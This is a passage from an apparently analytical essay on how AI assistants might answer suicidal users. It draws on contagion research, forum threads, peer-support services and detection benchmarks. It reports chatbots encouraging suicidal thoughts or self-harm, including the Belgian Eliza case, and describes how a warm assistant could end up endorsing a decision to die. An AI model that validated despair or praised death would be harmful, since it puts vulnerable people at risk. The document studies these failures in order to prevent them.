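|---|---|
| Describes a method | Deaths by the same method rose by 30% after celebrity coverage |
| Presents suicide as inevitable | Some studies link stories like this to more suicides |
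| Uses all-or-nothing language | Suicide rates rose slightly after such articles in Austria, but the link was not significant after controls |
| Praises the decision, or describes death as a release | Guidelines warn against glorifying suicide, and researchers associate romanticised accounts with contagion |
| Blames a single cause | Many guidelines warn against it, but the Austrian study found no link with suicide rates |
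| Describes how someone coped | Trials found a small fall in suicidal ideation among vulnerable people |
| Offers hope and says where to get help | Guidelines recommend both, but contact details showed no protective link in the Austrian study |

The example message already blames a single cause, expresses certainty and presents death as an escape. An assistant that summarises the message to be kind could repeat all three in more polished prose. "You're exhausted and you can't see this getting better" acknowledges the despair as the writer's present experience. "There is no way out and you want peace before the end" sounds just as sympathetic, but it states the despair as fact and makes death attractive.

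Using the table this way assumes that a suicidal person reacts to generated text roughly as readers react to a published story, and that the features that matter in a story about someone else also matter in a conversation about the reader's own life. Both assumptions are reasonable guesses. For protective messages, it also assumes that a small change on a questionnaire means a lower chance that someone acts. This has some support, since three of the four studies that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite found fewer suicides after stories about suicidal ideation.

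Direct research on chatbots does not yet settle the matter, because most studies grade the chatbot's reply without tracking what happens to the user. Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of how chatbots reply to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*. They call for research into how those replies affect people's clinical outcomes in the short and long term.

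*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 13.0% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to have suicidal thoughts, and 14.7% reported that one had encouraged self-harm. If those figures are roughly right, chatbots have encouraged these thoughts and behaviors in more than a few famous cases. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as encouragement, and adolescents who were already suicidal may have had more conversations in which it could happen.

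Accounts of individual cases are detailed but have no comparison group. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 news articles describing 36 cases, and notes that such reports come mostly from journalists and lack systematic clinical checks. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a close reading of chatbot language in suicide cases, describes a tone that became more poetic as talk of suicide became more concrete. This tone resembles the romanticised coverage that guidelines warn against, but the resemblance doesn't establish that it had the same effect.

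A better study would give volunteers with mild suicidal ideation a recovery story, either on a web page or through an assistant, and compare both groups with a third that reads something unrelated. This would test whether recovery stories are protective when an assistant delivers them, about which almost nothing is known. No ethics committee would let researchers test the opposite effect by giving suicidal people replies that praise death.

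### Whether "contagion" is the right word

A sceptic could object that the comparison fails because contagion research is about published accounts, large audiences and identification with a real person who died, and a private chat may have none of these.

The sceptic is right about the definition. If an assistant agrees that the writer of the example message would be better off dead, it has not exposed them to anyone else's suicide. "Encouragement" is a more accurate word, and encouragement can be dangerous whether or not contagion is involved. Contagion in the strict sense becomes a concern when a chat turns to someone else's death, for instance when a user admires a dead killer or asks for an account of a group that died together. An assistant that retells such a death in admiring detail does much the same thing as irresponsible news coverage.

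Research on suicide contagion is still relevant to private conversations with an AI assistant, even though they aren't published. Researchers study published stories partly because a story must reach many people to noticeably change a national suicide rate, but each of those people reads it individually. People can also be affected by a suicide that never makes the news. *Association of suicidal behavior with exposure to suicide and suicide attempt* (Hill, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies and found that such exposure is associated with a higher risk of suicidal behaviour, though some of that link may reflect shared hardship or family history. *Internet Pathways in Suicidality* (Durkee, Hadlaczky and colleagues, 2011) reports that people in online forums sometimes urge one another to carry out their suicide plans, although the same forums can also offer comfort.

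The person in the story does not have to be real. Werther, after whom the contagion effect is named, was a character in a novel. *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content* (2015) reports an experiment in which more vulnerable viewers became more suicidal after a film that ended in suicide, particularly if they identified with the character who died. Fiction may also be protective. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) reports a benefit from posts about hope and recovery by a fictitious influencer modelled on the account of a real survivor. In both cases, though, the audience saw a human being with a story. An assistant cannot die by suicide or recover from a suicidal crisis, and it is unclear whether users identify with it in the same way.

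A private chat could also be more influential than an article because a chatbot can adapt to one person's fears, answer their doubts and return to the subject every night for six weeks, as the chatbot did in the Belgian case. Repeated reporting of the same event across newspapers was one of the features associated with higher suicide rates in the Austrian study, but applying that finding to repeated conversations is another guess.

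The lack of a human speaker is a bigger problem for protective messages. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* notes that stories from people with lived experience have clearer benefits than other prevention messages, and an assistant has no such experience. It could pass on a real survivor's published account, but it should not pretend to have survived a crisis or invent someone who did. A person who already suspects that everyone is lying would have good reason to stop listening if they discovered the deception.

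The choice of story matters too. One of the newspaper articles in the pooled trials was about a man who got through a crisis with anonymous help from a crisis line. The writer of the example message might dismiss it as an advertisement for the people they distrust. They might find it easier to believe someone who also distrusted the system, still thinks parts of it are rotten, and stayed alive with a friend's help. None of the pooled trials tested a story like that on people who believe in a conspiracy.

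## What happens when people post suicidal statements on forums

People posted suicidal statements on internet forums long before chatbots could answer them, often among strangers who were joking, arguing or agreeing that life is worthless. Those threads are the closest human precedent for the example message, and they show what people replied, how long they took and occasionally what happened to the person who posted.

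### Disbelief, goading and rescue on a Swedish forum

The most detailed record comes from Flashback, a large Swedish forum known for its strong commitment to free speech. *Case study of posts before and after a suicide* (Westerlund, Hadlaczky and Wasserman, 2015) analysed 638 messages from one thread. A 21-year-old man started the thread shortly before noon on 11 October 2010, announcing that he had decided to kill himself and would let the forum watch. He died early that afternoon.

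Other members posted 21 replies before he died. Seven encouraged him, including the first, which wished him luck. Two more questioned whether he meant it, and Westerlund and colleagues count these as encouragement because they provoked him to prove that he was serious. Their headline finding that nearly half the replies encouraged him is based on all nine, but only a third of the replies did so outright. Another seven replies, all from the same three people, tried to talk him out of it or asked about his life.

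Those three people seem to have had some effect. The man wrote that he was close to changing his mind, although he did not want to give up his plan. Westerlund and colleagues consider this ambivalence typical of suicidal crises. They argue that a person who is still talking is still negotiating, with themselves and with others, and that goading or disbelief can cut the negotiation short. The thread shows that he was reading the replies and that they mattered to him, although one thread cannot show that kinder replies would have saved him.

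Some members traced his internet address and called the emergency services. Police and an ambulance reached his home at 14:05, more than two hours after his first post, and found him dead. In 59 of the 95 later posts about prevention, people argued that someone could or should have stopped him. One member regretted not phoning as soon as the thread appeared. Another said such threads were hard to believe because so many trolls post false or inflammatory messages to get a reaction.

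Many reactions were callous. Of the 344 posts that expressed an attitude to the death, 49% called it tragic or shocking, while 24% called it exciting, interesting or funny. Of the posts about whether the death was real, 10% treated it as a hoax. These figures count posts, not people, so a few members who posted often could have shifted them.

The thread's moderator wrote that people who want to die should be free to do so. Westerlund and colleagues suspect that this comment discouraged members who might have helped, and they recommend training for moderators. But the comment appears among the messages posted during and after the death, so it may have come too late to influence anyone. The moderator closed the thread that afternoon, but it reopened the next day and drew another 3,400 posts.

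Unlike 764 and the other nihilistic groups that *Distinctive Hallmarks* (Nocte, 2026) describes, Flashback had no stated aim of hurting anyone. The man posted in its section on mental problems, and Westerlund and colleagues suggest that people who sought out the thread may have had such problems themselves. The researchers attribute the jokes and disbelief partly to the taboo around suicide and partly to the many deceptive posts on the forum, which made members suspicious.

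### Consolation and encouragement among incels

Incel forums are different because the members know one another's troubles and often have the same ones. *Goodbye, My Friencels* (Daly and Laskovsov, 2022) analysed 80 suicide posts from incel communities on Reddit. The men wrote about the incel community, the other ways of coping they had tried, how their deaths would affect other people, and the afterlife. Daly and Laskovsov argue for treating incels as a group in need of suicide prevention, which they think would also help prevent mass violence.

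*Is Life Unlivable for Youth in Post-DEI America?* (Li, Mata and Nathan, 2025) found that the forums supported lonely and hopeless men but sometimes became places where members encouraged suicide. Sparks and colleagues likewise note that some incels urged others to follow through on their suicidal thoughts. How often this happens is unknown. The 80 posts came from a collection kept by a single Reddit account, so they are not a random sample, and a study of posts cannot show what proportion of replies consoled the poster or encouraged suicide.

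People do find consolation on these forums. *Alone Together* (Zdjelar, 2020), a thesis on about 3,400 posts from an incel forum, found that members mostly exchanged information and emotional support. PsyPost's *Support dynamics in incel forums reveal contrasts between problem solving and empathy* also describes men using these forums to look for advice, validation and reassurance.

On the forums, the safest way to console someone is to agree that nothing will help. Tirkkonen and Vespermann explain that anyone who offers encouragement risks being dismissed as a "normie", or outsider, just as a therapist would be. A member who tries speed dating may be accused of never having been a real incel, and one who mentions an ordinary conversation with a woman may be told off for bragging.

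In this way, a single reply can comfort someone and also push them closer to death. An invented example is "It never gets better for guys like us, brother." The words "guys like us" and "brother" offer belonging, which should help, according to the interpersonal theory. But "it never gets better" confirms the man's belief that his situation is permanent, which is the dangerous belief in the same theory. The person replying may intend only to offer belonging.

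Some incels post about their suicidal thoughts outside incel forums. PsyPost's *New study examines psychological drivers of suicidality in incel forums* describes research by Stefan Stijelja and Brian Mishara, who identified 116,266 users of incel forums on Reddit. Of these, 5,275, or about 4.5%, had also posted in r/SuicideWatch, a subreddit for people with suicidal thoughts. They may have wanted a different answer than other incels would give, though we can't tell their motives from these numbers alone.

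### Forums that respect the choice to die

Encouragement of suicide can sound kind. *Representing suicide* (Marsh, Winter and Marzano, 2021) compared discussions on Reddit with those on a forum whose members call themselves "pro-choice" about suicide. When someone on that forum disclosed a plan, others usually responded with sympathy, hoped that the person would find peace with whatever they chose, and wished them luck. On Reddit, people asked the person to talk about what was happening, offered hope and volunteered to listen.

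Users of the "pro-choice" forum say that outsiders misunderstand it. They argue that they also support members who want to recover or seek help, and that a place to speak openly can keep people alive. Marsh and colleagues take these arguments seriously and criticise researchers who side with prevention without examining why. The users may well be right about some members. Even so, a message wishing someone luck with a plan to die expresses approval of the plan, however gently it is worded, as did the three-word first reply on Flashback.

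An assistant trained to be warm and non-judgemental is more likely to make this mistake than to goad anyone. It could tell the writer of the example message that it respects their decision and hopes they find peace, which would sound compassionate.

### How r/SuicideWatch works

r/SuicideWatch sits at the other end of the range. It had more than 516,000 members in February 2025 and eight active moderators, according to Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory*. Its rules forbid trolling and promoting suicide, but they also forbid tough love and guilt-tripping, which well-meaning people often try. Members should not recommend specific therapies, self-help strategies or medications either.

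Forum rules cannot guarantee that a post gets a reply. Shimgekar and colleagues collected 59,607 posts from May 2023 to February 2024 and found that 19.5% had no comments. The average post received 2.5 comments, and half of all comments were 11 words or shorter. The dataset leaves out posts that users or moderators removed, so the true share without a reply could be higher or lower.

People whose despair comes out as contempt may get the least support when they need it most. *Psychosocial dynamics of suicidality and nonsuicidal self-injury* cites research in which requests for mental health support received fewer upvotes (Reddit's sign of approval) if they contained more negative emotion and swearing. It also describes *Discovering Shifts to Suicidal Ideation from Mental Health Content in Social Media* (De Choudhury, Kiciman and colleagues, 2016), in which people who received fewer replies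 and upvotes in mental health communities were more likely to post in a suicide forum later. People who are already withdrawing may also write posts that are harder to answer.

### Which replies came before suicidal posts

The most ambitious attempt to find out which replies help is *The Language of Social Support in Social Media* (De Choudhury and Kıcıman, 2017). It covers 880 Reddit users who had posted about their mental health between February and August 2014 but had not posted in r/SuicideWatch. Half of them went on to post there in the next three months.

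De Choudhury and Kıcıman then looked at the comments these people had received. For each of 11,278 words and two-word phrases, they compared users who had received a comment containing it with similar users who had not. They used each person's earlier posts and comments to estimate how likely that person was to receive the word or phrase, then grouped people with similar likelihoods. This method, propensity score matching, is meant to approximate a randomised trial when researchers cannot run one. Two raters, one a mental health professional, checked whether the grouped users were alike, and the final analysis excluded groups in which they often were not.

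The table gives some of the results. A negative number means that people who received the phrase were less likely to post in r/SuicideWatch later.

| Phrase in a comment | Difference in later r/SuicideWatch posting (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| "gently" | −31 |
| "fight the" (as in "fight the stigma") | −23 |
| "is helpful" | −12 |
| "depressed" | +30 |
| "proud" | +31 |
| "stay strong" | +52 |
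| "am sorry" | +53 |
| "I care" | +55 |

Single words mean little without context, so the raters also sorted 200 comments by the kind of support they offered. Among comments with the apparently protective phrases, 31% offered esteem support, meaning respect for the person or confidence in them, and 23% offered network support, meaning a sense of belonging among people with similar experiences. Among comments with the apparently harmful phrases, 40% only acknowledged the person's feelings, as in "I understand you are depressed", and 23% gave information or advice.

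The evidence is too weak to conclude that an assistant should stop saying sorry and start giving compliments. Only two of the paper's 20 most protective phrases reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and with more than 11,000 phrases tested, chance alone would produce many that do. The evidence for the harmful phrases is stronger, but they include "proud" and "stay strong", which both sound like esteem support.

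The commenters may also have noticed signs of trouble that the matching did not account for. People write "I am sorry" and "I care" when a post alarms them, so these phrases may indicate that the poster was already in serious trouble. De Choudhury and Kıcıman acknowledge that their method cannot remove such hidden differences. The outcome is also ambiguous, because posting in r/SuicideWatch is a way of asking for help. Some people who posted there may have been safer than others who felt the same and stayed silent.

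The results also apply least to people like the writer of the example message. Users in the groups that remained in the analysis expressed less anger and sadness, wrote less about themselves and more about other people, and referred more to the future. The study therefore doesn't show how best to reply to someone who is furious and sees no future.

A modest version of the finding is still plausible. Telling someone they sound depressed gives them no new information, and it can end a conversation as easily as continue it.

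### Peer support with moderators in the room

Researchers have rarely measured how peer support affects suicidal thinking. *Lived experience peer support programs for suicide prevention*, a review, covers seven programmes, only three of which had evaluation data. In one survey it includes, 31% of people who used suicide message boards said the boards had made their suicidal thoughts less intense. Although 22% felt more motivated to seek professional help, using the boards did not increase help-seeking elsewhere. The survey relied on users' own judgement of how the boards had affected them, and people harmed by the boards may have left before they could answer it.

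*Digital Catharsis or Harmful Exposure* (2024), an analysis of 1,989 Reddit posts about suicide and self-harm, concludes that the effect of posting depends on the individual. One theme was that people looked for support online to replace social connections they lacked.

People interviewed for *Online help for people with suicidal thoughts* wanted both peers and professionals involved. They felt that only someone who has been through it can truly understand, but they wanted professionals there to deal with trolls, glorification of suicide, and descriptions that might upset others.

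Supportiv, an American company, places up to five people with similar problems in a live text chat with a trained moderator. Software reads the messages and alerts the moderator to possible suicidal ideation. The moderator then asks, "Do you want to kill yourself right now?" If the person says no, they can stay in the chat. If they say yes or cannot confirm that they are safe, the moderator expresses concern and the service redirects their screen to a list of crisis lines and emergency services.

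*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) analyses 169,181 peer support chats from 2024, of which 3.19% involved suicidal ideation. The AI software detected it before the moderator in about four out of five cases. On average, moderators followed up 71 seconds after an alert, and they referred 5,472 users to crisis care.

The paper also reports that users became less depressed, lonely and despairing during their chats, but this is limited evidence that the chats helped. A language model scored emotions from the messages, and the analysis of each emotion included only chats in which that emotion was strong at the start. People who begin at a low point tend to improve somewhat whatever happens. The emotion analysis also excluded everyone with active suicidal ideation, and a count of referrals does not show whether those people contacted a crisis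 line or were safer afterwards. Every author is a current or former Supportiv employee. The study is good evidence that a team of software and people can respond within about a minute, but not that the response prevents suicide.

The example message would be a good test of this system. If its writer answered that they did not want to die tonight, they could keep talking to people with similar worries. If they could not say they were safe, they would get a list of the services they had asked not to see.

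### Contacting people who have not asked for help

All of these services wait for people to come to them. In *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, researchers in China (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tried contacting people first on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. After a young woman died in 2012, people in distress began commenting on her last post, and by July 2018 there were more than 1.3 million comments. The researchers trained software to identify comments that expressed suicidal thoughts.

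Over one year, the team sent private messages to 12,486 people. Each message offered encouragement, a questionnaire, details of hospitals and hotlines, and the chance to chat with a counsellor. The 12 counsellors, whose average age was 23, had experience with suicidal clients and received three hours of training for the project and monthly supervision.

About 44% of the people responded in some way, a high rate for an unsolicited message about suicide, and 2,321 wrote back. Among the 1,403 who gave valid answers to the questionnaire, nearly 90% reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, and 52% had never sought help from anyone. Most of those who had sought help thought it had been useless.

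It is unclear whether the messages helped. Liu and colleagues report that 69% found the approach acceptable, but they counted the midpoint of a seven-point scale as acceptable, and the average rating was only 4.35. About 11,000 other people gave no valid rating, and some of them may have disliked the message enough to ignore it.

In the month after contact, words about death fell from 0.37% to 0.31% of what people wrote on Weibo. Words about the future increased too little to show at two decimal places. The study had no comparison group, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people contacted at a bad moment might have improved anyway. They had planned to repeat the depression questionnaire a month later, but too few people filled it in.

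They scanned the comments without asking for consent, on the grounds that the comments were public. The British charity Samaritans made a similar decision with Samaritans Radar, a free app it launched in October 2014. People who signed up received an email when someone they followed on Twitter posted a phrase that suggested distress. The people whose tweets the app scanned had not agreed to this and did not know who was receiving the alerts. Critics objected that the app invaded their privacy and that a bully or stalker could use it to learn when someone was most vulnerable. In response, Samaritans suspended the app within a fortnight of its launch and later closed it permanently.

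The Weibo project privately messaged the person at risk, who could ignore the message. Radar alerted third parties, some of whom might have caused the distress. People may accept being noticed by someone who offers help but still object to being reported to others.

For someone with conspiratorial beliefs, even a private message could backfire. If the writer of the example message had posted it publicly and a stranger had privately replied that a computer had flagged them, they would have learned they were right about being watched. An assistant has an advantage because the person started the conversation and expects it to have read what they wrote. It would lose that advantage if the person found out it had secretly contacted someone.

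### What carries over to an assistant

An assistant responds to every message within seconds, at any hour, whereas one in five posts on r/SuicideWatch got no reply. But on Flashback, the delay that mattered most was between the first post and someone calling an ambulance. A fast reply shortens that delay only if it leads to help from a person.

An assistant also risks little by believing the writer. Flashback members had reason to be suspicious because trolls were common there, and an assistant has similar reasons because people also use it to write fiction or test its limits. But asking a joker whether they are thinking of killing themselves only causes mild annoyance, which is much less serious than treating a sincere statement as a performance, as the members did when they called the man a fake. For the example message, believing the writer means taking "I'd rather be gone" seriously without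 accepting that everything is rigged.

Tone is harder to get right. Shimgekar and colleagues had GPT-4o answer posts from r/SuicideWatch and compared its replies with those of members. GPT-4o followed the content of the posts slightly more closely, but its replies were more formal and more alike. Psychologists on the team found that they often lacked emotional depth and did not fit the individual. Newer models may do better. Still, a person who suspects that every institution reads from the same script will notice if an assistant's replies sound scripted.

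The role of group membership on these forums is mainly a warning for AI assistants. Incels reject comfort from outsiders, and an assistant built by a large technology company is very much an outsider. It cannot honestly write "guys like us", but it can show that it knows how the world looks to members and avoid the cheerful reassurance they have learned to despise. It can also truthfully mention that other people have held similar views and stayed alive.

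An assistant has no shared experience to offer, just as it has no recovery story of its own. "You are not alone" means something different from a chatbot than from a fellow sufferer. If network support protects people, an assistant can offer it only by helping the person find others.

A private chat also has no audience, so nobody goads the person, laughs at them or asks for proof, as people did in the Flashback thread. But the thread also had three people who argued with the rest, and members who traced the address and called for help, and a private chat lacks them too. When a forum member writes something dangerous, another member can object or a moderator can delete it, but nobody else was reading the Belgian man's six weeks of conversations with Eliza.

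## Detecting suicidal intent in hostile, ironic or coded talk

An assistant cannot respond properly to a suicidal statement that it mistakes for a joke, a threat or an opinion. The example message is relatively easy to read because "I'd rather be gone" is close to plain speech. A more guarded writer might say, "It's all rigged and the collapse is coming. Not that it'll be my problem by then." The second sentence could hint at a plan to die, but it could also come from someone who is 80 or about to move somewhere safer.

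### Why the signal is hard to read

People often mention death without wanting to die. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test messages about indirect distress, gives "Work is killing me today" as a harmless example. Software that reacts to single words will flag it anyway. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a model that screens messages for harmful content. Its false alarms came mainly from alarming words in innocent contexts, and its misses came mainly from harmful requests inside elaborate fiction.

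Jokes are even harder to interpret, because a joke about suicide lets someone mention the subject and take it back if the reaction is bad. A person who jokes about it may be testing whether it is safe to say more. *Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter* (2021) sorted tweets into serious and not serious, and counted sarcasm, exaggeration and uncertain cases as not serious. That may suit a study of how people discuss suicide in public, but a detector trained on the same labels to find people at risk would learn to treat ambiguous tweets as safe.

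Online groups also invent their own words for suicide and self-harm. Some are in-jokes, and others are respellings or innocent-looking substitutes that people adopt because platforms remove posts containing the usual terms. A fixed list of such words soon goes out of date, and an abbreviation that is alarming in one group may be harmless in another. For example, many of the messages in VEILED-SH contain an abbreviation that Singaporeans would recognise as a reference to the 2020 pandemic lockdown, but that an outsider might take for code.

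The purpose of a philosophical message can be unclear even when its wording is clear. A philosophy student and a person in despair could both write "What's the point of living?", so it helps that Tan and colleagues label the purpose of a message separately from its intent. Fiction poses a similar problem, since a story about a character who wants to die may be invented or may describe the writer's own life with the names changed.

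Anger can hide despair. In an invented example, a user writes, "They've wrecked everything and they deserve what's coming. So do I." A filter for hate or threats would probably react to the first sentence, as would a reader put off by the hostility, but the assistant should ask about the last three words. Nobody seems to have measured how often hostile messages conceal suicidal thoughts.

### One message at a time

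The simplest detectors judge each message on its own. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 600 Reddit posts from forums on subjects such as suicide, self-harm, abuse and depression. Mental health professionals had labelled the posts for seven kinds of crisis, including passive and active suicidal ideation, and for whether each crisis was past or ongoing. The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose exactly the same labels as the professionals for 82% of posts. GPT-5 did almost as well, while a small open model matched the professionals on 50% of posts. A majority vote among three leading models matched them on 84.5%.

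One recurring error was to confuse passive with active ideation, so a mismatch did not always mean that a model had missed a suicidal person. When someone hoped to die in their sleep, the professionals classified this as passive ideation, but GPT-5 classified it as active. The example message could easily cause the same confusion because it is near the passive end but hints at a deadline.

The scores may slightly overstate the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude. A psychologist reviewed 131 posts where the original labels differed from those models' answers, and could change the labels, but posts where they matched did not get the same review. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid answer for 14 posts because a content filter blocked them, which is a problem if the model is used to detect crises.

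Older models had more trouble with indirect statements. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, used a language model to write 1,308 messages that only hint at suicidal thoughts, then had GPT-4 grade the replies of eight models. The share of appropriate replies ranged from 36% for a version of Llama 3 to 86% for Gemini 1.5. But the test contains no harmless messages, so a model could score well by treating every message as suicidal. It also includes only messages that two human readers recognised as suicidal, which leaves out the most obscure ones.

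Newer models can recognise risk from a user's first message. In a simulation described in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both responded to a teenage girl's opening message by asking her directly about suicide.

AI assistants don't always ask what a person means, though. VEILED-SH contains 10,003 messages, most of them based on posts from Singaporean forums. Tan and colleagues tested five models from 2026 on 2,001 of these messages. When the test called for a supportive reply, the models gave one at least 90.5% of the time. They asked a clarifying question for only 60.0% to 82.5% of the messages that called for one, depending on the model, so a reply can sound caring and still leave it unclear whether the person wants to die.

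These figures depend on what counts as a good reply, and the experts disagreed about that. Tan and colleagues had three peer-support workers and three clinicians label the same 30 messages. On average, two peer-support workers agreed on only about half of the labels that either had chosen, and the clinicians agreed only slightly more. The researchers then built software to imitate each person's judgement and used other AI models to grade the replies. GPT 5.6 Terra fully met one imitated clinician's standard 37% of the time and another's 78%.

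No public test appears to cover suicidal statements in extremist or conspiratorial talk. CRADLE Bench draws on forums where people go to discuss distress, and Li and colleagues built their messages around troubles such as unemployment, bereavement and bullying. A useful test would add "I'd rather be gone" to half the copies of a rant about a rigged world, and would also present that sentence alone. A model that flags the rant without the sentence is reacting to the ideology, and one that flags the sentence only when it stands alone is missing it because of the surrounding rant.

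### The whole conversation

Some messages make sense only if the reader has seen earlier ones. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier (a separate model that sorts text into categories) did not flag the messages. The chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources, presumably because it could use the earlier explanation.

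Anthropic, which makes Claude, also uses a classifier to scan conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal ideation and for fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. Detecting either triggers a banner with sources of help. Including fiction guarantees some false alarms, since many novelists write about suicide, but the classifier doesn't have to distinguish stories that are really about their author from those that aren't. Anthropic has not said how many cases the classifier misses or how often the banner appears by mistake.

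Anthropic publishes tests of Claude's replies, and in late 2025 Claude did worse in long conversations than on single messages. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. The previous version, Opus 4.1, responded appropriately in 56% of the longer ones. Anthropic also tested ambiguous single messages, such as fiction and indirect expressions of distress, which are the closest match to hostile, ironic or coded talk, but it gave no score for them.

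In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its latest models responded worse in some ways than earlier ones to talk of suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely dealt with these problems by changing the standing instructions Claude reads before each conversation on Claude.ai.

### Several conversations

Someone may tell an assistant on Monday that they want to die, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask a question that looks ordinary. Unless information from Monday's chat carries over, the assistant has no reason to be careful.

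In May 2026, OpenAI described a feature meant to solve this problem, called safety summaries. A specially trained model writes short, factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can take them into account in later conversations. The notes currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time, that ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and that they are not a general memory of the user.

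In OpenAI's own tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, but we can work out the minimum earlier failure rates because the share of safe responses cannot exceed 100%. If the increases are relative, ChatGPT had previously failed at least a third of the long-conversation tests and at least 28% of those that spanned several conversations. If they are in percentage points, it had failed at least 50% and 39%. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not show how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use.

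The percentages also don't show how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from better replies, and OpenAI doesn't report a false alarm rate. It found that the summaries made no meaningful difference to which replies users preferred in everyday chats, but people wrongly marked as suicidal could be too small a group to affect that result. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because an error in a summary could influence replies for as long as the summary exists.

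Research on social media suggests that a person's history can reveal what a single message does not. In *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*, Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit users before their first post in r/SuicideWatch. Two psychologists read the earlier posts of 150 users and found nothing explicitly suicidal in 87% of cases, and only vague or indirect distress in the rest. Even so, a model trained on users' earlier activity could distinguish future r/SuicideWatch users from other people with about 95% accuracy. But the other people had never taken part in a mental health forum, which made the comparison easy, and the model may partly have learned to detect an interest in mental health.

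A change in routine is sometimes a signal. *Bridging Online Behavior and Clinical Insight* (Sobol, Lissak and colleagues, 2025) examined the YouTube channels of 42 people who had attempted suicide during the period when they were posting videos. Before the attempt, they spent less time than the comparison groups on ordinary channel business, such as addressing their audience and promoting their videos. A clinical expert who reviewed the list of topics had not identified this one as relevant to suicide. All 42 survived and talked about the attempt in a video, so they may differ from people who never speak about it. An assistant might notice a similar change when a talkative user becomes curt, but people become curt for many reasons.

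### Why most alarms are false

The false alarms that make suicidal users hard to count are an even bigger problem when a detector screens single messages. A detector's sensitivity is the share of suicidal messages that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other messages that it doesn't flag. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent, which would be 500 in a million. A detector with 90% sensitivity would catch 450 of them. If its specificity were 99%, it would also flag 1% of the other 999,500 messages, or about 10,000.

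| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal messages caught | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| False alarms | 9,995 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 4% | About 31% |

Better sensitivity would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the 99% detector caught all 500 suicidal messages, only about 5% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct at 90% sensitivity, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,200 harmless messages.

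The study of Ash found a milder version of this problem in real use. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the software's results, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. An AI judge had flagged all six, but it had also flagged five of the other 594, so five of its 11 flags were wrong despite a specificity of 99.2%.

Ash users had agreed to share their data and were using a mental health app, so 1% of these conversations were positive. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.05%, about 94% of the flags would be wrong. Six cases are too few to show that the judge rarely misses anyone, since its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

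Benchmark scores hide the problem of false alarms because benchmarks contain so many people in crisis. About 69% of the posts in CRADLE Bench describe a crisis, and half of the people in the Reddit study went on to post in r/SuicideWatch. A detector's flags would also be more reliable on a forum where suicidal messages were common. If one message in five was suicidal, about 96% of the flags from the detector with 99% specificity would be correct.

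The setting should therefore affect how readily an assistant reacts. A remark like "Not that it'll be my problem by then" deserves more attention after an hour of hopeless talk than in a chat about pension reform. Conspiratorial conversations may contain more suicidal statements than average, but without a measured rate nobody can say how much more readily an assistant should react in them.

### What a weak signal justifies

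If a flag is right only 4% of the time, the assistant has good enough reason to ask the person whether they are suicidal, but poor reason to send their conversation to a human reviewer. In the worked example, the assistant would ask 9,995 times unnecessarily and give a suicidal person a chance to answer 450 times. Having people review all 10,445 flagged messages, at five minutes each, would take about 870 hours, nearly all of it spent reading the private messages of people who were not suicidal.

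The team that studied Ash ran into this limit. In September 2025, clinicians reviewed every conversation that the AI judge had flagged in at least one of four runs but the safety classifier had missed. Of the 276 they read, 231 were false alarms. The workload was unsustainable, so the team required at least three flags out of four for the December batch, and false alarms fell to 33 of 68. Raising a threshold usually means missing more people, but among the September conversations with only one or two flags, clinicians found no one at risk whom Ash had left without crisis resources.

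Asking about suicide also works as a second test. Suppose that 90% of the suicidal people in the example say so when asked, and that 5% of the others give an answer that sounds suicidal. About 905 of the 10,445 flags would remain, and 45% of those would be right. These rates are invented, and the 90% is probably too high, because a meta-analysis that Shimgekar and colleagues cite found that only 46.3% of people with suicidal thoughts disclose them. At that rate, about 29% of the remaining flags would be right, and more than half of the suicidal people would have answered no. An assistant should therefore not treat a "no" as final if the person goes on to talk about having no future.

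Asking about suicide when there is no risk can also do harm. A crime novelist will soon tire of being asked every evening, and a suspicious person may feel interrogated. But the harm is small, and the person can correct the mistake immediately. Human review should require stronger evidence, such as a stated plan, a deadline or a direct "yes". OpenAI uses human reviewers for users who seem to be planning to harm others, and has said that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

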